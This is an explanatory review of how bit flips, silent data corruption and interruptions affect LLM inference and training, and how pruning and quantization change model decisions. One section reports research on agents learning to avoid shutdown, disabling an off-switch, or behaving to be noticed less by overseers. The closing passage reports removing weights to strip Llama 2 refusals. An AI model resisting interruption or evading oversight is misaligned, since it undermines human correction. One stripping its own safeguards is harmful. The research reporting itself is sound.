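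Formats that limit how far a flip can move a number should then be safer. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, found that they are. Among floating-point formats, float16 held up best and bfloat16 worst. Models compressed to 4-bit or 8-bit integers kept nearly all their accuracy, because a flipped integer stays within a narrow range. (Compressed models usually also contain some floating-point scale factors, which a flip could still inflate.)

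Someone who deliberately chooses which bits to flip can do far more harm than random faults do.

### How one error spreads

If a bit flips in a weight, the layer that uses it produces one wrong number for every token, because it applies the same weight to all of them. The next layer mixes each token's numbers, so every number it produces for every token is slightly or badly off.

A flip in an activation starts smaller, with one wrong number for one token. The next layer spreads the error across that token's numbers but not to other tokens. In an example that Sun and colleagues traced, the error largely disappeared at the next scaling step, where the model divides a token's numbers by a measure of their overall size.

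Scaling doesn't always help, though. If one of 4,096 numbers is enormous, the division reduces it to about 64 but shrinks all the others almost to zero, so that layer loses nearly all its other information about the token. With bfloat16, the numbers can also overflow to infinity, and further arithmetic then gives results that aren't numbers.

As a model reads a prompt, it saves some results for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses for all later tokens. An error that survives the layers can enter this cache and stay there for the rest of the reply. Huang and colleagues flipped bits directly in the cache, which lowered accuracy on science questions by 0.2 to 0.8 points, less than flips in the weights did. The loss varied a lot between layers. Phi's accuracy was 82.5% with flips in layer 8 of its cache and 73.3% with flips in layer 9.

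The error may then change a token. An activation error that changes neither the cache nor a token disappears when the step ends. But a wrong token stays in the text, so the rest of the reply can go wrong even after the hardware is working normally again. Sun and colleagues show an example in which a plus sign turned into a minus sign in the second step of a maths solution, and the mistake carried through to the final answer.

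Faults at most tokens do little harm. Huang and colleagues took one maths problem and injected 100 faults at every fourth step of the model's solution, up to step 64. At most steps the answer almost always stayed correct, but at two steps accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect that the sensitive tokens are the ones the reasoning depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation, and that a word like "the" can change without affecting the answer.

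### How much accuracy do models lose?

Sun and colleagues injected over 13 million faults, mostly into models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Each run had a single fault, which flipped one or two bits in an activation, or two bits in a weight. They left out single-bit flips in weights because error-correcting memory would repair them. They divided each model's score with faults by its score without them.

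By this measure the average loss was 2.28%. The largest was 13.09%, for Qwen2.5-7B on grade-school maths problems with faults in its weights. The average loss was 1.65% on multiple-choice tests and 3.2% on tasks in which the model had to write its answer, where an error has more chances to spread.

The averages combine two very different outcomes. With faults in the weights, 13.28% of the answers to the maths problems were distorted, meaning they contained repeated or meaningless tokens. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time. These percentages are so close that flipping the top exponent bit probably distorted the answer in most cases, while flipping only other bits rarely did. Flips confined to the fraction bits never caused distortion.

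Sun and colleagues restored the weight after each run, but on a real server a flipped weight would stay wrong until someone reloaded the model. About seven times in eight the flip would change little, and otherwise the model might fail at almost everything, so the operator probably wouldn't see a steady 13% loss on maths problems.

Huang and colleagues tested three models on 13 tasks, flipping one bit per run. Averaged over the models, the worst loss was 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tests and 5.01 on tasks with written answers. The 5.01-point loss came on a programming test where the undamaged models averaged 42.4%, so it was a relative loss of about 12%, close to Sun and colleagues' relative figure of 13.09%.

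### What the wrong answers look like

Sun and colleagues inspected the generated text and found that its quality had fallen significantly even where accuracy made the model look resilient. Some outputs were distorted, while others read normally but contained wrong information. In the maths tests, the subtly wrong answers usually outnumbered the distorted ones, except for Qwen2.5-7B with faults in its weights. Some of the subtly wrong answers were probably ordinary mistakes, because the study classed every incorrect answer as corrupted, even if the undamaged model would also have got it wrong.

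Huang and colleagues noticed that, after a fault, the DeepSeek model they tested sometimes switched from English to Chinese, the other main language in its training data. Anthropic traced a similar symptom, stray Thai and Chinese characters, to a bad configuration, so an operator can't infer the type of fault from this symptom alone.

In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) sorted corrupted outputs into four kinds: garbled tokens, mixed languages, fluent text with broken logic, and answers that stop too early. They flipped a share of the bits in a model's weights and gradually raised that share. On competition maths problems, broken logic was the main symptom at the lowest rates, mixed languages and early stops appeared at intermediate rates, and nearly everything was garbled at high rates. On programming tasks, broken logic dominated up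 to a rate of one bit in a billion, and above that all the corrupted outputs were garbled.

A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so an error rate of one in a billion flips about 112 of them at once, including about seven top exponent bits. Wen and colleagues' results therefore describe what happens as faults accumulate, and the mildest symptoms are the most relevant to a single fault. Those symptoms include fluent answers with flawed logic, which are also the hardest errors to recognize.

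### Many faults end in a crash

The experiments described so far changed only weights, activations and stored context. A processor also handles memory addresses and loop counters, and a flipped bit in one of those can stop the program. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included such faults. It tested them on a GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, by flipping bits in the registers, which hold the values that an instruction is using. The six models tested were small, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights.

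With one random fault, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced a different text, and with eight faults 85.6% did. If each fault independently had a 21.7% chance of having one of these effects, eight faults would affect 1 − 0.783⁸ = 85.9% of runs, so the faults seem to act separately. By contrast, the critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B had to fail together to destroy the model.

Crashes were much more common than silent errors for most bit positions. Flips in the lower bits of a register crashed 17% of runs on average and silently changed the output in under 1%. Flips in the top exponent bit were again the exception, silently changing the output in up to 24% of runs for some models. In one case, such a flip turned 0.2 into about 6.8 × 10³⁷.

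Over 90% of the crashes came from causes such as invalid addresses, registers or instructions. If an address is wrong but still valid, the program keeps running and reads or writes in the wrong place. Chai and colleagues examined 200 silent errors and found that 11% arose this way and the other 89% were numerical.

These results make a single fault in calculation look easier to catch than the other studies suggest, since a crash is obvious. Chai and colleagues also counted a single changed token as a silent error, even if the answer was still right. But their experiment didn't cover faults in stored weights, which did the most damage in Sun and colleagues' tests.

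### When and where a fault does most harm

In multiple-choice tests, bit flips in activations were most harmful when they occurred while the model was computing the first output token. On yes/no questions, Huang and colleagues' three models averaged 83.7% without faults, 82.8% with a fault while the model was reading the prompt, and 79.5% with a fault at the first token. Faults at later steps made no difference.

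That is partly an artefact of the test, because the first token is the answer and nothing after it counts. But the first token also mattered in the programming test, where a fault at that token lowered the average from 42.4% to 38.5%, while a fault at a random later step lowered it only to 42.0%. Some of the later faults may have occurred after the program was complete, which would make the difference look larger than it is. Still, it's plausible that early tokens matter more, since all later tokens depend on them.

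A fault's position in the model had a smaller effect. On science questions, Phi scored 81.3–82.2% with faults in any of its first 29 layers and 80.2–80.4% with faults in the last three. Errors in earlier layers pass through more layers, which dilute them.

The most sensitive part of the last of these layers was the down projection, the same kind of matrix that holds the super weights. Faults there lowered accuracy on the yes/no questions by 7 to 10 points, depending on the model. Huang and colleagues argue that the down projection concentrates an error in fewer numbers because it shrinks a token's list of numbers, while the earlier expansion spreads the error out.

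Other studies rank the vulnerability of a model's parts differently. Chai and colleagues found that the output layer, which produces the score for each token, was the most vulnerable component in all six models they tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first layer was far more sensitive than the later ones. Wen and colleagues instead found the attention and feed-forward parts more sensitive than the output layer.

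Some of this disagreement comes from the methods. Wen and colleagues flipped a fixed share of bits, so the feed-forward parts, which hold most of the weights, received the most flips. Chai and colleagues counted how often an error that had already reached a component changed the text, and no later layers can dilute an error in the output layer. For now, a list of one model's sensitive parts is a poor guide to which parts are sensitive in another.

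### Mixture-of-experts models

The evidence is mixed on whether mixture-of-experts models cope better with random faults than ordinary models. They might, because a flipped weight in an expert has no effect until the router chooses that expert. Sun and colleagues compared an eight-expert version of Llama 3.2 with the ordinary 3-billion-weight model. The eight-expert version was slightly more vulnerable on multiple-choice tests but less vulnerable on translation and question answering.

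The proposed explanation is that, while the model reads the prompt, an error spreads and changes which experts the later routers choose. A model without routers can't fail this way. In a longer answer, most later tokens don't use the faulty expert, so the damage fades.

Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini with its larger mixture-of-experts sibling, Phi-3.5-MoE, using multiple-choice tests only. With faults in the weights, they got the opposite result:

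| Fault while the model reads the prompt | Points lost, Phi-3.5-mini | Points lost, Phi-3.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, science questions | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| Weight, yes/no questions | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| Activation, science questions | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Activation, yes/no questions | 1.29 | 2.06 |

Each study tested only one mixture-of-experts model, so the conflict may reflect differences between the two models. Comparing harm per fault also understates the total harm to the bigger model. Phi-3.5-MoE has about 11 times as many weights as Phi-3.5-mini, so at the same fault rate per bit it would have about 11 times as many flips. Even with half the harm from each flip, the total would be greater.

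Both studies found that the router is sensitive to faults. When Sun and colleagues flipped bits only in routers, the choice of experts changed in 78.6% of runs, and 47.4% of those runs produced at least one different token. So about 37% of router faults changed the text. A random fault will rarely hit the router, which contains less than 0.1% of the weights in Huang and colleagues' model.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

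Written reasoning gives an error more text to spread through, but it also gives the model a chance to correct it. Sun and colleagues tested this by having two models solve the same maths problems with and without written reasoning. Activation faults during the reasoning hardly ever changed the final answer. With faults in the weights, accuracy with reasoning fell to about 90% of normal, which was still better than without reasoning.

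The comparison isn't quite fair. A fault during reasoning hits one of many tokens, most of them unimportant, while nearly all of the few tokens in a number-only answer matter. Longer answers also take more computing time, which exposes them to more faults. Still, the result suggests that a brief disturbance mid-solution is usually harmless, which fits Huang and colleagues' finding that only two of the steps they tested were sensitive.

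Maths problems still had the largest average loss of any task in Sun and colleagues' study, 3.85%. A task that needs several correct steps can be fragile even if writing the steps down helps. Writing them down doesn't help the model recover from lasting damage, such as the missing super experts, probably because that damage affects every step.

### How often do these faults happen?

All the losses above are for cases where a fault has occurred. Multiplying them by the rate of faults in the field would give the loss users should expect, but that rate is poorly known.

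The best public figures for memory errors come from Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*. They analysed 855 days of logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Its 848 Nvidia Ampere GPUs had 32 double-bit memory errors, or one per 62 years of GPU time. At that rate, a request that occupies one GPU for ten seconds would have about a 1 in 200 million chance of encountering one. The chance may be lower in normal operation, because most of the errors occurred while the machine was still being tested.

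A double flip on these GPUs also rarely leads to a wrong answer, because the hardware detects it. The GPU then tries to replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one. If that fails, some of these GPUs can stop the affected program and block off the bad memory. Sun and colleagues let their models keep running with the doubly flipped weight, so their results for weights apply mainly to hardware without such protection, or to rarer flips that escape it.

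Cui and colleagues found that GPU memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the GPU's other parts. Faults in those other parts usually made the job fail. But the logs contain only the faults that the hardware detected, so we can't tell from them how often a GPU computed something wrong and kept running.

Meta reports that silent data corruption now affects about one device in a thousand in its data centres, whereas soft errors had historically been reduced to about one fault per million devices. At the current rate, a service with 10,000 processors would have about ten that sometimes compute wrongly. Meta doesn't state a time period or how often a defective device makes a mistake, so we can't calculate a risk per request from this figure.

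Fault-injection studies are a poor model of defective chips. Most of these experiments put one random bit flip into one request, which Sun and colleagues justify by noting that two soft errors in the same request are extremely unlikely. A defective chip, however, can repeat its error whenever it processes data that triggers the fault. According to Meta, thousands of users may receive incorrect results, and tracing small deviations to the device responsible can take extensive debugging.

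## What do faults and interruptions do to a model in training?

An interrupted training run usually loses little but time, because engineers can restart it from a saved copy. Hardware that keeps running but computes incorrectly is more dangerous, because its errors can enter the weights and every later training step builds on them. Most of these errors are harmless, but a few have ruined a model.

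### How one wrong number reaches every machine

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. The model reads a batch of text and predicts each next token (the forward pass). The software then computes the loss, which measures how bad the predictions were. For language models, the loss is usually the natural logarithm of perplexity. In the backward pass, the software computes the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. Finally, a routine called the optimizer moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

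A large training run divides each batch among many groups of processors, and each group holds its own copy of the model. After the backward pass, the groups add up their gradients and all apply the same total. Suppose 1,000 groups each compute a gradient of about 0.01 for some weight, but a fault turns one group's number into 10¹⁹. The total is then about 10¹⁹, and all 1,000 copies get the same wrong update. Comparing the copies afterwards wouldn't reveal the fault, because they would still match.

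The optimizer can prolong the damage. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for each weight. With the settings that Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) used in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, these are

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

where g is the newest gradient. Leaving out some small terms, the weight then moves by η m / √v, where η is the learning rate. If one g is enormous, m becomes about 0.1g and √v about 0.032g, so the weight moves by about 3.2η, however large g was. That limits the immediate damage. But m takes dozens of steps to fade, and in that time the weight moves about 32η in the wrong direction. The other average, v, takes about 700 steps to halve, and until it has shrunk the weight learns too slowly.

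Most training software also clips the gradient, scaling the whole gradient down if its size exceeds a limit. Altenbernd and colleagues found that clipping fails when the size is infinite, because the scaling factor is the limit divided by infinity, which is zero, so every gradient becomes zero. A large run would lose all the processors' work on that step, and the optimizer would update the weights using only its averages of older gradients. Without clipping, the result can be worse, because an infinite v stays infinite and the weight never changes again. One of their runs stalled completely for this reason.

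### Restarting from a checkpoint

When a run stops, engineers restart it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. For the restarted run to match an uninterrupted one, the checkpoint has to contain more than the weights:

- The optimizer's averages, m and v. If they restart from zero, AdamW's correction for early steps makes the first move almost exactly η for every weight, including weights that had barely been moving because their gradients kept cancelling out.
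- The step number, because the learning rate usually follows a schedule.
- The position in the training data. Without it, the run may repeat some text and skip other text.
- The state of the random number generators, which decide such things as the order of the data.

Even then, the two runs match exactly only if the processors add numbers in the same order, because of the same rounding that makes a model's replies vary at temperature zero. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a failed network card can change that order. Changing the number of processors also changes it, and in one of their tests this shifted the loss more than a faulty processor did. ByteDance, where they did this work, now fixes the order in all its production training and says this changes the time per step by less than 0.01%.

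An inexact restart, like a different shuffle of the data, probably produces a slightly different model of about the same quality on average.

Faults and interruptions mainly cause a training run to lose progress. If a run saves a checkpoint every hour, a failure at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) describes a team that lost a lot of progress this way on one model. The team lost much less on its next model, which had 123 billion weights, after it began saving more often and added a way to save the current state before a deliberate stop.

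### How often training stops

The best-known public figures come from Meta's Llama 3 405B, which trained on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned, for things like firmware upgrades, and 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Only six were silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without warning.

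The run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Meta saw few loss spikes and never had to intervene to correct diverging training, so hundreds of interruptions did no obvious harm to the model. However, there may have been more corruptions than the six that somebody noticed.

In a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, silent corruption and other numerical problems caused 37 interruptions. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers (*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring weights, out of 2 trillion, had jumped by more than 10 million.

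One paper estimates that a training job on 100,000 GPUs will have a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. The paper proposes restarting only the group of GPUs that contains the failure while the other groups continue, which raises training time to 80%. The model then learns from less data per step for a few minutes. In tests with 256 GPUs, this made the loss vary more during training but had no significant effect on the final model.

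### Silent corruption in production

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checked ByteDance's training jobs for silent corruption over 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss that was no longer a number, so there is good reason to treat Meta's figure of six as a minimum.

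AEGIS uses two kinds of check. One is a checksum for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing time. To check the product AB, the software adds up each row of the result and compares it with A multiplied by the row sums of B. The two should be equal:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| B | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| AB | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |
| Row sums of AB | 41 | 93 |
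| A × row sums of B (11 and 15) | 41 | 93 |

If a faulty chip returned 23 instead of 22, the first row would add up to 42 and the check would fail.

Rounding also makes the two sides differ slightly, and the low-precision numbers used in training make the difference much larger. AEGIS therefore computes its checksums from the more precise intermediate sums inside the GPU. If a result still looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation later, when the GPU would otherwise be idle.

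The other check adds less overhead. To save memory, training software often throws away the activations from the forward pass and computes them again in the backward pass. AEGIS compares short fingerprints of the two results, which should be identical. This type of check found 12 of the 18 incidents. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, uses the same repeated computation.

In production, AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%. To keep the slowdown that small, it applies the checksums to only a sample of operations, so it may have missed some faults. Other tests during the same period found one more faulty GPU, which had made its error in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover.

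Testing the hardware before training can miss faults, because a faulty GPU may work correctly nearly all the time. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training job 50 times on one faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. On eight machines with known faults, the manufacturer's tests found two, while AEGIS found all eight when run ten times on each. Many faults also develop with use. Of the faulty GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, only a quarter showed errors before entering service, while 40% first showed them after about a year.

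These faults can make training hard to predict. ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, and the loss spiked in at least six of them, at different steps, while other runs went normally. A bug in the code would usually appear at the same point each time. In another case, a GPU miscounted the tokens going to each expert in a mixture-of-experts model, and the program crashed later, at a correct line of code. Engineers tend to suspect software first, and Zheng and colleagues say the search for a bug that doesn't exist can take days or weeks.

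Each incident that AEGIS confirmed recurred on the same GPU, so the incidents came from lasting defects rather than cosmic rays. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but the fault returned a month later.

### Training on machines known to compute wrongly

Production data shows how often corruption happens but not what the model would have been like without it. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran identical jobs on healthy machines and on 15 borrowed machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they sometimes computed wrongly. They had removed every other source of variation, so any difference had to come from the faults.

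The first test checked the output of each attention and feed-forward part, replacing wrong values with right ones so that errors couldn't build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. The worst got 2.9% of the attention outputs in the forward pass wrong, while the mildest made about one error in 100 trillion values, and only in one type of calculation. Errors often came in bursts, and some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100.

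Next they let errors build up within a single training step, then reset the weights to the healthy machine's values. Even on the worst machine, the difference between the two gradients was at most 5.1% of the size of the correct one.

In the last experiment, the researchers trained a model from scratch on each machine and let the errors accumulate. The loss looked the same on every machine, but the weights drifted steadily apart. Most machines drifted at a similar rate, even though some made errors far more often than others. The weights on one machine matched those on the healthy machine exactly for 450 steps, then quickly drifted away. Training itself seems to amplify small differences, so a fault only has to introduce one.

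A fault can change a model's weights without making the model worse. Ma and colleagues also took an existing 7-billion-weight model and trained it further on question-answering tasks. On one reading test, the model from the healthy machine scored 90.8%, and most of those from faulty machines scored about 90%. When a fault had changed the model, it usually answered around 5% of the questions differently from the healthy machine's model. Shuffling the training data differently on a healthy machine changed 6.7% of the answers, so most of the faults changed no more answers than ordinary chance does.

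A model trained on one faulty machine scored zero on this test after its loss spiked near the end of training. Models trained on other machines had earlier spikes but recovered because enough training remained to repair them. The same faulty machine produced normal models on other tasks, so an engineer can't tell whether a model is bad just from knowing that its machine is faulty.

Later experiments at Amazon, on 12 faulty machines, help explain when corruption does serious harm. The researchers varied the learning rate and compared the final loss with that of a healthy machine:

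| Learning rate | Starting point | Worst result on a faulty machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | From scratch | Loss 0.17% higher |
| 0.001 | From scratch | Loss 0.32% higher |
| 0.005 | From scratch | Training diverged |
| 0.005 | Healthy checkpoint at step 2,000 | Loss 0.05% higher |

Faults do more damage at a higher learning rate, which makes training less stable even on good hardware. They also do more damage early in training, since the same high rate was nearly harmless when training began from a healthy checkpoint.

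Model size also mattered. One machine made no errors with the standard model, but training a much wider model on it failed with NaN (not-a-number) values, and skipping the affected steps didn't save the run. The larger model may use the hardware more intensively and so trigger faults that a smaller one doesn't. A small trial is therefore weak evidence that a machine is safe to use for a large training run.

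### Repeating a suspicious step

Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults at chosen locations by flipping bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training small models on a single GPU. As in running models, only flips in the exponent did measurable harm.

Faults in the backward pass were much worse than those in the forward pass. The overall size of the gradient was normally about 2, but some backward-pass faults raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹. A wrong activation in the forward pass could also distort the gradient, but usually only slightly.

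The frequency of faults also mattered. After 1,000 steps, a model with 60 million weights had a loss of 4.30 without faults, 7.38 with faults at every step, 4.77 with faults at one step in ten, and 4.30 again with faults at one step in a thousand. Training repaired the damage when there was enough time between faults.

Their detector looks at the size of the change that the optimizer is about to make to the weights. It raises an alarm if this size jumps much more between two steps than it did early in training, and it becomes more sensitive when the gradient jumps too. The software then computes the step again. They tested this over 10,000 steps, with faults beginning about once every 100 steps and lasting up to five:

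| Model size (weights) | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

For the smallest model, the faults raised perplexity from about 33 to 37. Training lost about 30 to 40 steps of progress with each fault. The detector slowed training by only about 1%.

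The researchers switched the faults off during recomputation, which made the test easier than real training, where a defect may still be present when the system repeats a step. Zheng and colleagues found GPUs whose error rates ranged from one replay in 100 million to every replay, and repeating a step on a GPU that fails every time would produce another wrong answer. The detector also misses corruption that doesn't cause a large jump, such as the slow drift that Ma and colleagues saw, although that drift rarely made the model worse.

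### When a learner is trained by its interruptions

A model that restarts from a complete checkpoint carries no trace of the interruption. In reinforcement learning, however, an agent (any learner that acts, not only a language model) learns by trial and error from rewards. If someone interrupts it, it can learn from the reward it lost.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it gets no reward. Even if we ignore the time it takes to go out, the average reward for carrying boxes is now 0.5, less than for sorting. The robot learns to stay inside, although the person only wanted to keep it out of the rain. Deleting the interrupted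 trips from its experience isn't a reliable fix, because that can also bias what it learns.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" defines an agent as safely interruptible if it learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. In the paper's method, the interruption overrides the agent's actions. When a robot is made to go back inside, for example, its records look as if it chose to. Whether the method works depends on how the agent learns.

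Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action, which earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

Q-learning: r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

The factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less. Q-learning uses the best action available in the new situation, while Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next.

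Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and going back empty-handed is worth 0. If we ignore γ and any later jobs, Q-learning values the trip at 1, because it uses the value of the best action, carrying a box, even when somebody overrides that action. Sarsa averages over what actually happens, including the interruptions, and values the trip at 0.5. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the agent's own strategy instead of the one imposed on it.

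The result depends on how the system records the interruption. If the records showed that the robot had tried to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning would also learn a value of 0.5 for carrying.

The proof also requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so the override can't work every time from the start. The probability that it works has to rise gradually towards 1, which is a drawback for an emergency stop. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out this limitation and proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulated world, where its rewards appear to continue. That method works only if the agent doesn't detect the switch.

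*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents learning together. If an agent stops every night at 2 a.m., its operators may want it to leave its work in good order beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suspect that planned stops like this need a completely different solution. Yudkowsky's *Interruptibility* (2017) treats the topic as part of corrigibility, the broader problem of building an advanced agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes.

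Orseau and Armstrong left open whether their approach extends to methods that adjust the agent's strategy directly. This is the most relevant question for language models, because developers commonly use such methods, called policy gradients, to train them with reinforcement learning. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes one in which an agent can press a button to disable its off-switch. It classes both policy-gradient methods and Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. By the same logic, if a language model received no reward on tasks that its overseers stopped, training would favour whatever made them stop it less often. That might be better behaviour, or just behaviour that they were less likely to notice.

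## Which behaviours are lost first, and are safety behaviours among them?

Mild damage usually changes the decisions a model was least sure about, whatever their subject. These sometimes include safety behaviours, such as refusing to help with a crime. After damage, some models refuse far less often while everything else seems fine, others refuse as often as before, and a few refuse more often.

Most of the evidence comes from pruning and from quantization, which stores every weight in fewer bits and so removes a little of each weight's precision. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. If the allowed values for a group of weights are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.033 becomes 0.04, an error of 0.007.

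### What pruned classifiers get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained an image classifier 30 times at each level of pruning, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than the average, and the images that most pruned networks labelled differently from most unpruned ones.

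| Change to the network | Overall accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Stored in 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Stored in 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Pruning 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only four points, but some classes lost much more and others gained slightly. The smaller counts in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because with 1,000 classes and the usual 5% threshold, about 50 would appear significant by chance. Even 16-bit storage, which hardly alters the weights, affected 58 classes and 2,019 images. Pruning 30% therefore probably had little effect beyond ordinary variation, while pruning 70% or more clearly had a larger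 one.

Hooker's group also asked 85 people to describe a sample of the images. Of the affected images, 44% required a choice between very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, and about 20% had a label that was wrong or that a person couldn't have worked out from the picture. Each figure was 9% for the other images. So some of the answers the pruned networks lost were doubtful to begin with.

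In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on text. They used two older types of language model, BERT and BiLSTM, on four classification tasks. They trained 240 unpruned models and 9,600 pruned ones, using eight pruning methods at five levels, with 30 training runs for each combination of model type, task, method and level.

One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Pruning half of BERT's weights with the method that preserved accuracy best overall changed the majority answer for 5% of the sentence pairs, and pruning 90% changed it for 13%. Deleting weights at random instead changed it for 11% and 66%. The task has three possible answers, so 66% is about what you would get if the pruned models gave the same answer to every pair.

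The affected texts were longer than the rest and used harder words. In one example, the pruned models judged that a sentence about a woman painting a mural contradicts the statement that a woman is painting. Tropeano and colleagues emphasize that these texts account for most of the loss in accuracy, but this is largely true by definition, because the majority of pruned models and the majority of unpruned models agree on every other text.

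### Close decisions change first

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, offer a simple explanation for which decisions change. They studied reward models, which score answers so that other software can pick the better one. Let m be the margin, the difference between the two scores, and let σ be the typical size of the disturbance that quantization adds to it. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, the chance that the decision flips is

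P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A decision with a margin of half σ has a 31% chance of flipping. At two σ the chance is about 2%, and at three σ about 0.1%.

In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method, at least 89% of the flips had margins below two σ. The formula only roughly predicts the number of flips. It overestimated the number in all 30 combinations, but greatly underestimated it for one chat model that acted as a judge (24% predicted, 38% observed).

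As with other compressed models, the average could hide these flips. Quantizing one reward model with a billion weights lowered its accuracy on 2,985 comparisons only from 88.41% to 88.38%, but it changed 119 decisions, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. The model had originally made about 2,640 right decisions and 346 wrong ones, so quantization reversed 2% of the right decisions and 17% of the wrong ones. The model's scores for the two responses were probably closer together in the comparisons it originally got wrong.

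Larger reward models made fewer close decisions. The share of decisions within two σ fell from 25% for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, to 7% for the largest, with 8 billion.

Answers to questions about social groups follow the same pattern. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 quantized models on 13 sets of questions. On some sets, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no significant change in the average score. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. When the researchers made a model less certain before quantizing it, more of its answers flipped, which is good evidence that uncertainty is a cause.

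The changes didn't cancel out for every social group. Bias rose by as much as 18.6% for some and fell by as much as 14.1% for others. Unlike with the reward models, larger models weren't consistently steadier. Perhaps that's because many bias tests use deliberately ambiguous questions, which give a larger model no better grounds for a confident choice.

When damage flips a close decision, the model usually picks the runner-up, which is often a mistake it already made occasionally. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this for quantized agents. The mix of failures before quantization had a correlation of 0.97 with the mix afterwards, and only 0.18% of the failures were new. One model already invented plausible names for tools that didn't exist, and quantization made this worse. The damaged reading network of the 1990s also made more of the errors it was already prone to. A log of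 the intact model's failures therefore gives an operator a fairly good list of the failures mild damage will bring, but doesn't show when they will happen.

Heavier compression can still cause a known kind of failure on inputs where the original model didn't show it. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that three models stored at 3-bit precision gave stereotyped answers on 6–21% of the test items where the originals had shown no bias. The compressed models also chose "unknown" 17.4% less often.

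### Does refusal depend on a small part of the model?

Losing a super weight damages nearly everything a model does, but refusal may be easier to lose on its own. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. These weights made up about 3% of the total. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests that got past the model's refusals from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests changed little.

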